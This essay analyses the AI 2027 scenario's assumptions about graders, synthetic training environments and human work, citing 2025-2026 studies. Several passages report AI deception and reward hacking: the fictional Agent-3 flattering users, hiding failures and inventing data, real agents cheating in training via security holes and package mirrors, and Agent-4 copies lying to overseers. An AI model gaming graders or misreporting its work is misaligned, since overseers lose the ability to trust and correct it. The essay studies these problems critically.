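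Some of Agent-3's later behavior in the story is consistent with training by a grader that misses certain faults. In April, Agent-3 flatters its users, hides evidence of failure and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it occasionally invents data. The AI Futures Project presents this as a problem of honesty, but it is also a problem for the claim about subjective work, because a judge that rewards exciting results and misses the tricks would let those tricks into the training data. Agent-3 passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones, but it still tells users what they want to hear on philosophical questions.

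The story is still consistent despite these failures. A judge can make a model more capable while also teaching it bad habits, and the scenario is clearly meant to show both. But the useful part of the judge's signal would have to outweigh the errors month after month, and the scenario doesn't address whether it would.

OpenBrain can check Agent-3's judgment by asking it to evaluate the same plan twice, once as OpenBrain's own work and once as a competitor's, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This works even if nobody knows the right answer. It catches a judge that is swayed by who wrote something, but misses a statistical trick that the judge overlooks both times, because the two verdicts agree.

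### How well models work without a scorer

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, comes closest to giving evidence. One of the gaps it tries to measure is between tasks with clear feedback and tasks without it. To cross this gap, an AI has to complete large software projects with no tests supplied and only a vague description of what to deliver. The gap concerns doing such work rather than grading it, but the two skills are related, because a programmer who can't tell which of two drafts is better will struggle to finish a vague project well.

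Lifland's median estimate for the time needed to cross this gap is six months. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's is three months, and that of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is just over eighteen. The ranges are very wide, with Lifland's running from 0.8 to 45 months. His intuition is that an AI that can do long, difficult projects with feedback should be able to handle vaguer ones fairly easily, since long projects already contain many vague parts. The best argument he gives against this view is that he and others have repeatedly seen fast progress on tasks that are easy to check, with less real-world effect than they expected. AIs may be getting better at these tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what works.

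Some evidence for this comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with a scoring program that participants can run at any time. FutureSearch cites figures showing that AI agents ran the program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times. A substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the initial settings until the score went up, which is a good strategy when the score is right.

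Frequent resubmission would be a much worse habit with the imperfect grader from the example above. If an agent submits only bad drafts, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted within 22 tries. That takes about 45 minutes at thirty tries an hour. Human experts, at 3.4 tries an hour, would need more than six hours to reach the same odds. The habits that agents developed with exact scorers are therefore the ones that would most help bad drafts get past a model judge.

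Jurkovic also looks at METR's results on "messier" tasks, which tend to have worse feedback. On messier tasks of under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best success rate, about 60%, in February 2025. Models had passed that level on the cleaner tasks fifteen months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. These models are old by now, and the lag may have changed.

His median estimate of three months is hard to reconcile with his own numbers. From RE-Bench, he calculates a total gap of 12 to 24 months, then halves it because he expects AIs that can do very long projects to have closed part of it already. That leaves six to twelve months. Halving the seven-month lag on longer tasks would get close to three, though he doesn't do this. His estimate seems to be lower because he thinks training on easily graded tasks might generalise well. So the forecast relies on much the same hope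 as the story, that skill learned with exact grades will carry over to work without them.

FutureSearch is more doubtful about synthetic data. It warns that if training for projects with hundreds of thousands of lines of code needs synthetic examples, generating examples that complex could be a huge challenge. It estimates that learning to handle such projects would take 11 months, while Lifland and Jurkovic both estimate three.

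None of these estimates set the date in the story. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly set out the authors' reasoning. The takeoff forecast had some influence on the order and spacing of the milestones, but the forecasts came fairly late, and moving the events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. He also recalled that when the writing began, Kokotajlo felt AIs were already very good at most things except long-horizon work, and that the main remaining job was to train them for it. On that view, long tasks are the hard part and judging the results is a detail, which may be why the authors wrote so little about judging.

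### The human work inside synthetic data

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond in one sentence to the objection that gathering human data will hold up AI research, saying that synthetic data will probably ease the bottleneck. This is quite plausible for tasks with tests, because people write the tests once and models can then practise against them many times. It is less clear for subjective work, where quality depends on people's judgment.

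Agent-2 can write its own training data only because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. OpenBrain also draws on its own large codebases, which the AI Futures Project lists as one reason the company's models become good at AI research. A common technique for giving a model its personality requires little new human writing. Someone writes a paragraph describing a helpful, honest assistant, and a model produces many conversations while following that description. The company then trains on the conversations with the description removed.

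The two real models that the scenario cites as precedents for rejection sampling also depended on people, although the models generated most of the new text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 partly on answers to human-written prompts, and it picked the best answers with a second model trained on human preferences. DeepSeek could grade R1's mathematics and code with fixed rules, but it began the training with a few thousand worked examples that people had helped to clean up.

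OpenBrain would need people in this role for as long as its judges can be wrong about subjective work. Few people are needed to estimate a judge's error rate. If experts assessed 400 bad attempts and the judge had accepted 10% of them, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 7% and 13%. Even if each assessment took an expert two working weeks at $100 an hour, all 400 would cost $3.2 million, which is tiny compared with $5.4 billion of computing. But even with 400 experts working in parallel, the assessments would take two weeks. OpenBrain would have updated Agent-2 about fourteen times by then, so the company would have the error rate of a judge it no longer used.

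## Models that build their own training environments

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain can "quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for research taste and large-scale coordination once Agent-3 has taken over all of the company's coding in March 2027.

It gives an example of an old environment and a new one. The old one is an engineering test in which the agent gets some GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and instructions for experiments, and its score depends on how well it does a machine-learning engineer's job. The new one is an open research task in which a thousand copies of the agent share a few hundred GPUs, an internet connection and some research challenges. Their instructions end with "The more impressive it is, the higher your score."

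A program can grade the engineering test. If the agent has to train a model that spots tumours in scans, the environment can hold back a thousand labelled scans and count how many the agent's model gets right. Open research has no labels to check against, and the passage doesn't explain who or what decides how impressive a result is.

Until then, slow feedback and scarce data had made research taste hard to train. Faster coding helps with the shortage of data, because Agent-3 can write thousands of environments in the time people would need for a few. It helps much less with slow feedback. Suppose an experiment takes two weeks to code and two weeks to run. If Agent-3 codes thirty times faster, the result arrives after about two weeks instead of four. OpenBrain can get more results per month by running many experiments at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait for each one.

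### Which parts of the work are coding

To build an environment, a company has to choose a realistic task, build the workspace, write the grader, check that an agent can solve the task but can't easily cheat, and set the difficulty. The table shows these steps for OpenBrain's two examples.

| Stage | Engineering test | Open research task | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Pick a dataset and something to predict from it | Pick questions whose answers would matter | No |
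| Building the workspace | Install the tools and load the data | The same, plus a way for a thousand agents to share work | Yes |
| Writing the grader | Compare predictions with hidden labels | Decide what makes one result more impressive than another | Only for the engineering test |
| Checking the task | Run a known solution and look for leaked labels | Find out whether a false or trivial result could score well | Partly |
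| Setting the difficulty | Count how many attempts succeed | Run several expensive attempts and compare them | Mostly computing |

A superhuman coder could build the workspace for either the engineering test or open research with almost no effort. It could also write the engineering test's grader in minutes. Coding a grader for open research is easy once you know what it should reward, but nobody has told Agent-3 what that is.

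Environments for large-scale coordination are much easier to build than environments for research taste. OpenBrain could give a thousand agents an old payroll system with a million lines of code and have them rewrite it in another language. The grader can check the new version against the old one, because both must calculate the same pay for any set of shifts. It can also measure how long the agents take and how often they overwrite each other's work. Agent-3 could turn a lot of existing software into environments like this, so the scenario's claim is quite believable for coordination.

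### What models can already build

Much of this work no longer needs people, and automating it didn't require a superhuman coder. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the automatic methods into two groups. A model either writes the environment as a program or generates the environment's responses itself, for example by making up the page that appears when an agent clicks a link.

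Three systems show the progress in programmed environments. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) breaks working software projects and has an agent repair them. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, an agent collects data on a subject such as travel, writes tools for using the data, and invents problems that the tools can solve. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write imitation shops, banks and travel sites, each with its own database.

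| System | What it produced | What people supplied | What had to survive | Result on tasks outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-smith* | 50,137 tasks | 128 software projects with their tests | The change had to break at least one test; 50.1% did | 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from about 7% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks | Task categories and a search tool | At least one of 100 attempts had to succeed | Gains on three tool-use benchmarks |
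| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks | 100 names of popular websites | Each coded part had to run; over 85% did so first time | 65.9 on a tool-use benchmark, up from 53.8 (8-billion-parameter model) |

Building environments this way costs little. Yang and colleagues spent $1,360, or less than three cents a task, and about 20 hours of one person's time. Most of the tasks that AI companies buy from vendors cost hundreds of dollars or more. An environment in *Agent World Model* cost about 57 cents. If the scenario meant only that models would be able to produce environments in bulk, it came true well ahead of schedule.

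Researchers have automated OpenBrain's engineering test too. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a strong model proposes machine-learning tasks based on real public datasets, builds them, and drops the ones it can't get to work. The method in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also invents the data. It takes the structure of an existing task, writes a hidden rule that links the data to the labels, adds noise, and scores the agent on unseen examples. It also tests the scoring program on a dummy entry before any agent uses it.

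But in much of this work, a strong model produces the training material for a weaker one. Yang and colleagues trained their model on 5,016 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 58.2% on the same benchmark. GPT-5 wrote and helped to grade the environments in *Agent World Model*, and the models that practised in them were small by current standards, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (weights). OpenBrain leads the field and has no better model to learn from, so Agent-3 has to build environments that can improve Agent-3 itself.

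DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can write tasks hard enough for it to learn from. When the company sampled 50 such tasks, the model that had written them solved only 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%.

### Starting from the answer

A model can set problems it couldn't solve itself if it starts from the answer. It can change one line of a working program to break it, then keep the original as the solution. If it writes a hidden rule for a dataset, it already knows what the agent has to discover. DeepSeek describes its tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify, and gives the example of planning a three-day trip with rules about hotel prices, restaurant ratings and ticket costs. Finding a plan that obeys every rule takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check a finished plan.

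This shortcut doesn't work for research taste. If OpenBrain knew which of ten research directions would succeed, it wouldn't need an agent to choose one. OpenBrain could instead use old decisions whose outcomes it knows, and ask Agent-3 to choose as if it were back in 2025. OpenBrain's records would suit this because they include failed experiments that nobody publishes. But Agent-3 must not have seen the outcomes in training, and faster coding doesn't increase the number of old decisions.

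A model could also act out the environment. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, in which a model starts from records of real interactions and works out step by step how an environment would respond. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, the method beat all the alternatives by over 30%. Wang and colleagues got worse results from simulation. When GPT-5 acted out the environments, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on the same tool-use benchmark, slightly less than before training and far less than the 65.9 it reached with real programs. Each team was comparing its own method with other people's, so it is still unclear how well simulation works for websites.

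A simulated research experiment would return results in seconds, which would eliminate the wait for feedback. But those results would only be predictions, so an agent trained on them would learn the assumptions about machine learning built into the simulator, including any errors.

### Where realistic tasks come from

The people who supplied material for these systems contributed more than the small amounts of labour suggest. Programmers wrote both the 128 projects in SWE-smith and the tests, so the model didn't have to make a grader. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the invented environments make up about 5% of the agent training tasks. The coding tasks come from real problems and repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek accepts an environment only if the human repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

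How a model creates a task also affects how much an agent learns from it. Yang and colleagues compared bugs that a model inserted on request with bugs that appeared by accident when a model rewrote a function from its description. A small model trained on repairs of the accidental bugs solved 8.8% of the benchmark, compared with 5.7% for the deliberate ones. Training on bugs created by undoing real repairs gave a similar result, 9.2%.

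It is less clear whether real tasks beat invented ones overall. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real GitHub tasks, finds SWE-smith slightly worse, and concludes that realistic data matters more than volume. But when Yang and colleagues compared equal numbers of successful attempts, their own set, SWE-smith, scored about eight points higher than SWE-Gym. Both comparisons used real GitHub problems as tests, which ought to favour real training data.

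By 2026, DeepSeek was basing training environments on records of real work, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company's staff and outside partners volunteer records of their sessions with its latest model. The company keeps the complex coding sessions and the ones where the model did badly, and uses models to turn them into environments. It also builds imitations of the office software that appears in the records. The company credits "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to better data and environments, since it didn't change the training method. This strongly supports the scenario's claim that environments matter, although it is the company's own assessment.

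Specialised fields seem to need experts at this stage. For semiconductor work, the pipeline in *Micius-Flash* (2026) starts from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. Environments built without reference to real work tend to be too tidy. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that automatically built environments are often idealised, unlike the tools and people an agent meets later. OpenBrain's task is easier than imitating another company's chip factory, because its agents train for work inside OpenBrain, where the company can watch that work and copy its problems.

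### Which skills carry over

DeepSeek also tested whether practice on invented tasks helps a model in environments it hasn't seen. It trained one version of its model only on the invented general tasks and compared it with a version that had practised only searching and coding. The first version made large gains on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were new to it, while the second didn't improve on them.

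This result partly supports OpenBrain's plan. A company can't count on coding practice to teach a model everything else, so it makes sense to build environments for each weak skill. But Agent-3's skill at coding is then little reason to expect it to have good research taste.

The tasks in these studies are also short. In *Agent World Model*, an agent takes 8.5 steps on average, and the gains shrink as the tasks get longer. On the tool-use benchmark, training added 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls, 15.3 on medium ones and only 1.1 on the hardest. On a second benchmark, the gain fell less steeply, from 9.3 points to 4.5. These models are small, and larger ones may learn more from the same practice. Still, the trend suggests that this training would help least with very long tasks, such as research projects that take months.

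Task difficulty also has to keep up with the agent. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares ways of making a verified task harder, easier or just different to suit the current agent. Each method used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 environments, so at $15 per million tokens an environment costs less than 50 cents. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs the environments alongside the agent, so they improve together.

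DeepSeek's check of 100 attempts would be expensive for OpenBrain's open research task. If one attempt uses 300 GPUs for a week at $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $100,000, so checking a single task would cost about $10 million. An impressiveness score reduces the need for such checks because two attempts will rarely get the same score, so there is almost always a difference to learn from. But the score only helps if better research scores higher.

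### Environments that reward cheating

A filter that keeps any task with at least one successful attempt doesn't distinguish honest solutions from tricks that fool the grader. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task honestly on each attempt, the task has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing the filter after 100 attempts. If a task is impossible but the agent fools the grader in 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of passing, so the filter is more likely to keep the broken task than the good one.

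DeepSeek tries to catch this in its newer pipeline. Several agents attempt each coding task, and another agent reads their attempts and looks for mismatches between the task and its tests, and for ways to cheat. If it finds any problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also re-audits a task whenever a new training run uses it. The company trains its model to write tasks that are both difficult and correct, but describes this ability as "far from perfect".

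*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its agents still frequently try to cheat in training. Some exploited recently disclosed security holes in the software around them, and some got answers from servers that store copies of software packages. Both tricks could work even with a perfect grader, because the holes are in the workspace. Agent-3 would be better than today's models at both closing such holes and finding them. In the scenario, copies of the same model do both jobs, so the outcome depends on whether closing every hole is harder than finding one, which it usually is.

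Ordinary bugs are a smaller problem, and a superhuman coder should catch most of them, because good programmers test for such mistakes. Two models that reviewed 100 of the environments in *Agent World Model* found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, though these bugs made only 12–14% of the tasks impossible. Many came from inputs that the program wasn't written to handle, such as an empty field. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's environment code ran 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5's, but 89% of Claude's environments had bugs.

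Security problems can also stop training. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported pausing some RL training on safety and security grounds, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenBrain has no such pause in the spring of 2027, even though its new environments connect a thousand agents to the internet. A two-week pause would take up about 15% of the roughly thirteen weeks between the start of March and the start of June.

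### How often graders are wrong

Public evidence about faulty graders comes mainly from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 are all fine. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken.

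These are test sets, so they give only indirect evidence about training environments. Training can also tolerate some of these faults. A test that rejects every solution only wastes computing. A test that accepts one correct solution and rejects others does more harm, because it teaches the model to guess what the test writer had in mind. Tests that accept wrong solutions are worse still, and in one of the Centre for Future Generations' stories, AI-built verifiers fail. Even so, it is worrying that OpenAI found so many faults in a set that people had already checked for them, because a company with fifty thousand training tasks can't give each one that much attention.

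Cheating makes it hard to measure progress as well. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. The upper figure is about 24 times the lower, a gap of about four and a half doublings, which would take a year and a half at one doubling every four months. OpenBrain would face the same uncertainty in judging whether a month in its new environments had made Agent-3 better at research.

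### A grader for research taste

Wang and colleagues trained the same small model with three different graders to test how much a grader needs hard evidence. When another model graded its attempts from the transcript alone, the score on the tool-use benchmark fell from 54.9 before training to 51.9. A program that compared the database before and after each attempt raised it to 55.7, and a model given both the transcript and the program's findings raised it to 64.5. The larger models didn't get worse with the transcript-only grader, but they too did best with the combination.

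OpenBrain could give its research grader some evidence of this kind by rerunning experiments to check whether it gets the same results. This would catch invented data and many statistical tricks, but it wouldn't show whether the results are useful.

Citations are one possible source of evidence on what turns out to matter. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2.1 million papers published through 2024 to make 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Models were trained to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model without this training. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, after the training period.

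They then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each starting paper, that model writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 120 comparisons for sixteen ideas. An idea's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The feedback arrives almost immediately because nobody has to run an experiment.

This is the best evidence that OpenBrain's plan could work for research taste. It avoids the slow feedback by using years of reactions from human researchers. These reactions are plentiful, so the scenario may be too pessimistic about the shortage of data.

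But the judge sees only a title and an abstract, so an idea that would fail in the first experiment can score as well as one that would succeed. Citations also depend on fashion and on how many people work on a topic. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar way of training on citations and calls them a "noisy but scalable proxy". The pairs are also fairly easy to judge because one paper was clearly more successful, whereas a research manager often has to choose between two ideas that both look good.

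Models may also learn to exploit such a judge, or cheat while being trained as one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that the first attempts to train a forecaster with RL alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. The researchers addressed this by first training the model on examples of proper reasoning. This fix is workable for a forecaster because its arguments can't change the recorded outcome of each comparison, but an agent that writes its own ideas can keep adjusting them until the judge rates them highly.

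OpenBrain's secret research has no citations, so the company would have to train a judge on the outcomes of its own experiments. It could do that quickly for ideas that take a week to test. For ideas that take a year, it wouldn't know how good the judge's choices in March 2027 were until March 2028, three months after AI reaches superintelligence in the scenario.

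## When human work stops counting in AI 2027

Until OpenBrain can train a good judge of research, it depends on people who already have research taste. In June 2027 a few of its researchers still make a difference, and the AI Futures Project writes that they know "these are the last few months that their labor matters".

That remark is about the best researchers, who choose what to study and which experiments to run. OpenBrain also employs engineers, who used to write the code, and pays contractors to record long tasks. These groups do different work, and their roles shrink at different rates.

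### Contractors, engineers and researchers, month by month

The second column of the table gives the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes three weeks' worth of progress in one week, including the time it spends waiting for experiments to finish.

| 2027 | Multiplier | Contractors | Engineers | Best researchers |
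|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | Record long tasks | Manage teams of agents | Manage teams of agents, and have better research taste than Agent-2 |
| March | 4 | No mention | Manage Agent-3, which does all the coding | Still have better research taste than the AIs |
| June | 10 | No mention | Mostly can't contribute | Still add research taste and planning |
| September | 50 | No mention | Can barely follow | Can barely follow, and every copy of Agent-4 is better at research than they are |

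The contractors don't reappear after January, even in the endings or the appendices. It would be consistent with the story for OpenBrain to dismiss them in March, when Agent-3 arrives, or to hire more of them to record the skills Agent-3 lacks.

Large numbers of paid workers return in 2028 to build robot factories in both endings, but this time the AIs teach them. In the slowdown ending, the AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each piece of equipment. The cameras would also record a vast amount of physical work that would be useful for training robots, but AI 2027 doesn't discuss using it that way.

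In January Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and in March Agent-3 takes over the coding. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because it needs their skills to manage teams of agents. The copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, which comes to 1.5 million days of human coding every day. If OpenBrain had 3,000 employees, each would have to supervise 500 days of work every day. In practice they would have to read summaries and trust most of what the agents had done.

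In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of its non-American employees, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety, because its defence contract now requires security clearances. These criteria have nothing to do with ability, yet the AI Futures Project describes the loss as "only somewhat costly", because AI already does so much of the work. By July, even Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model that OpenBrain releases to the public, is better than the company's typical employee.

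### What a 50% slowdown means

In June OpenBrain's multiplier is 10. In an appendix on how the company runs that month, the AI Futures Project writes that removing all the human researchers would slow research by 50%, leaving the AIs with a multiplier of 5. So half of OpenBrain's pace still depends on people, even though most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully that month.

(The appendix also has AI speeding up total progress about fivefold, but that is a separate calculation. It averages the tenfold gain in algorithms with the growth in computing power, which AI hasn't sped up.)

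OpenBrain would lose 50% of its progress without the people. Without the AIs, its multiplier would drop from 10 to 1, a loss of 90%. The two losses add up to 140% because most of the progress needs both, so the 50% isn't the share of the research that people do. For example, a researcher who picks the right experiment needs agents to run it, and the agents waste their time if they run the wrong one.

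Measured by how much progress OpenBrain would lose without them, people are worth more to the company in June than ever before. Without AI, the entire research staff would make one month of progress per month. With Agent-3, OpenBrain would lose five months of progress per month if it sent them all home. Since most of the staff add nothing and some do harm by micromanaging their agents, nearly all of that value must come from a few people at the top. They don't write code, and they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have found.

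A few people could plausibly still matter this much. OpenBrain has far more labour than it can use, and its progress is limited by computing power, a quarter of which goes to experiments. Suppose one in ten of the experiments that the agents choose alone gives a useful result, and a good researcher's advice raises that to two in ten. The same computers would then produce twice as many useful results. A researcher could have this effect with a few good decisions a day, even if the AIs had tested most of his ideas three weeks earlier.

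But the appendix gives no calculation for the 50%, and a different guess would change the story a lot. If removing the people slowed research by only 10%, the AIs alone would have a multiplier of 9, so OpenBrain could move almost as fast without human researchers. At 90%, the AIs alone would be no faster than the company was before it had any AI. OpenBrain could measure this fairly easily by dividing its experiments between two equal clusters, one directed by its best researchers and the other by the AIs, and comparing the results after a month.

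For human work to stop mattering by September, the AIs have to improve faster than OpenBrain's overall multiplier, which rises fivefold between June and September, from 10 to 50. The multiplier for the AIs working alone has to rise tenfold, from 5 to about 50, because they must also replace what people were adding. In the AI Futures Project's list of milestones, an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive part of AI research arrives in August. That leaves about two months to teach the AIs the research taste and planning that OpenBrain had not managed to teach them by June.

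Faster progress also makes human judgement less useful, even if the judgement stays as good as ever. At a multiplier of 10, almost a week of progress happens in the sixteen hours between leaving the office and returning, and the researchers in the story do wake up each day to about another week's worth. At 50, more than a month of progress happens in those sixteen hours, and a researcher with excellent taste who took September off would miss about four years of it.

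The researchers also learn about those years mainly from the AIs' own reports. Agent-3 sometimes makes dull results look exciting, so a misleading report about May's work could lead a researcher to choose badly in June.

The one job people keep after September is deciding whether to trust the AIs. In the race ending, OpenBrain has about ten researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. Many copies of Agent-3 write code for them, but they can't rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so their own judgement limits how fast they work. In the slowdown ending, the company brings in several dozen outside experts, and hundreds more have joined by January 2028. The experts question separate copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies.

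In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps human staff even though its AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, because it doesn't fully trust the AIs and only people can give it an independent opinion. By April 2028, the staff can't keep up well enough to provide that check either. The AIs have written most of the safety tests, and they tutor the staff at their screens.

### Learning efficiency comes last

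The September chapter begins with AI rapidly catching up with people in learning efficiency. Agent-3 has made discoveries about learning algorithms, and OpenBrain uses them to build Agent-4. By then, AI has been doing all the company's coding for six months and has sped up its research at least tenfold.

The writers chose this order deliberately. Scott Alexander explained in a comment on his blog that data efficiency comes later, "downstream of the intelligence explosion", the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In the story, AIs at the start of 2027 learn from data about as efficiently as the models of early 2025 did, and by the end of the year they learn more efficiently than people.

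In the September chapter of AI 2027, Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much calculation as a human brain to learn a skill. This is a measure of compute efficiency. The writers had wanted to give a figure there for data efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt, but they struggled to find a good definition.

To get the 4,000, the AI Futures Project starts with a rough estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning everything he knows took about 10²⁴ operations. Agent-4 would need 4 × 10²⁷, or 4,000 times as many, to reach the same level. OpenBrain uses ten times that to give the model ten lifetimes of knowledge, and the training occupies a large part of its computers for about three weeks.

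The total computation is the number of examples multiplied by the computation spent on each, so this doesn't determine how many examples Agent-4 needs. Suppose a person learns to run a month-long project well after doing ten of them. If Agent-4 spends as much computation on each project as the person did, it needs 40,000 projects. If it spends 4,000 times as much on each recording, it needs only ten, and if it spends a hundred times as much, it needs 400. OpenBrain's 20,000 contractors could record 400 month-long projects in a month with most of the contractors free for other work, but recording 40,000 to teach a single skill would occupy all of them for two months.

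The models before Agent-4 are even less efficient, by an unspecified amount. According to a footnote, small AIs can learn some narrow skills, such as playing a particular game, from very little data, but the general-purpose models of 2025 seemed to need more data and more computing than a person to learn a wide range of real-world skills.

This inefficiency probably best explains why OpenBrain needs contractors at all. A model that learned like a talented new employee could watch a few projects and then practise on its own. By November, Agent-5 learns even better than that. It can quickly teach itself to surpass the top experts in fields where it has had no special training, using whatever material is easily available. If contractors matter anywhere in the story, it should be in the months before September, when the models still learn slowly and OpenBrain is trying to teach them its hardest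 skills.

Before September, OpenBrain can make up for inefficient learning by having its models attempt more projects. Once it has Agent-3, its 50,000 virtual coders can each do about a month of coding in a day, so they could attempt up to 50,000 month-long projects a day, more than any company could record. If a model needs thousands of times as many projects as a person to learn, OpenBrain may be able to supply them, as long as something can grade the work.

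This works much less well for research projects, because agents still have to wait for experiments to finish and share the computers that run them. A slow learner would therefore have the most trouble with research taste, which is also the skill people keep longest in the story.

The 50,000 coders don't help before March either, because they don't exist yet. In early 2026 Agent-1 is bad at even simple long tasks, such as winning a video game it hasn't played before. A year later Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. Models that learn inefficiently have to acquire most of the skills that separate the two, and the recordings are one of the few sources of help.

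The main question is whether models that learn slowly can discover how to build models that learn quickly. There is a good case that they can. Learning efficiency is easier to measure than most things in research, because you can train two small models on the same thousand examples and test which learned more. Agent-3 can draw on the published work on machine learning and the brain, and it can run many of these tests. A program grades them, so this is the kind of problem that OpenBrain's methods suit best.

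However, a trick that helps a small model often does little for a large one, and testing it on the large one costs much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves say that models' failure to learn enough from each example is one of the problems that might need new science to solve.

If AIs stayed inefficient learners for a long time, people would remain valuable for rare or new work, such as finding an undocumented fault in a system, because they can apply something they saw only once, years earlier and in a different place. AI 2027 answers that there isn't time for this to matter, because the AIs become superhuman learners by the end of 2027. But the fact that this happens in the story isn't an argument that it would happen in reality.

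### What people were still doing in 2026

By September 2026, real AI companies described a division of labour a bit like OpenBrain's in January 2027. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and "still set our research priorities". OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after the superhuman one appears in the story.

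Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. Because this figure counts only successes, the share of all attempts that succeeded without help is even lower. If 80% of attempts succeeded, for example, fewer than 40% did so without help.

This "over half" and the 50% in the story measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks in which someone intervened, whether by typing one sentence or by spending an afternoon repairing the agent's work. The story's figure is how much speed OpenBrain would lose if nobody ever intervened. A company could have people intervene in every task and lose only 5% of its speed without them, or have them intervene in one task out of a hundred and lose half, if that task was deciding what the other ninety-nine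 were for.

Anthropic's figures have risen faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise even the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index will be too high if they overrate work that resembles their own. The index improves on a count of finished tasks by trying to measure who is in charge.

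The numbers are much higher for engineering alone. *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code Anthropic merged in May at over 80%. But the share of code is a poor measure of the share of work, so this is less like OpenBrain in March 2027, when AI does all the coding, than it looks. If an engineer spends a morning deciding how a payroll system should treat night shifts and Claude then writes all 200 lines, Claude's share of the code is 100% and the engineer's morning isn't counted.

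All these numbers come from companies measuring their own products. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) offer a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

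Two cases is a small sample, newer models have come out since, and the original authors may have preferred research that looked like their own. Even so, the result supports the order of events in *AI 2027*, in which AI masters the engineering well before the research. If anything, the test was easier than what OpenBrain needs by September, because the agents started with a question a good researcher had already chosen.

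### Contractors don't show up in these figures

None of these measurements shows how much a company depends on data contractors. They record who does the research now, but contractors do their work before the model is finished. If Claude fixes the payroll bug without help, an index of automation will count the whole job as AI-led, even if Claude learned to handle night shifts from a task and tests that a contractor wrote last year.

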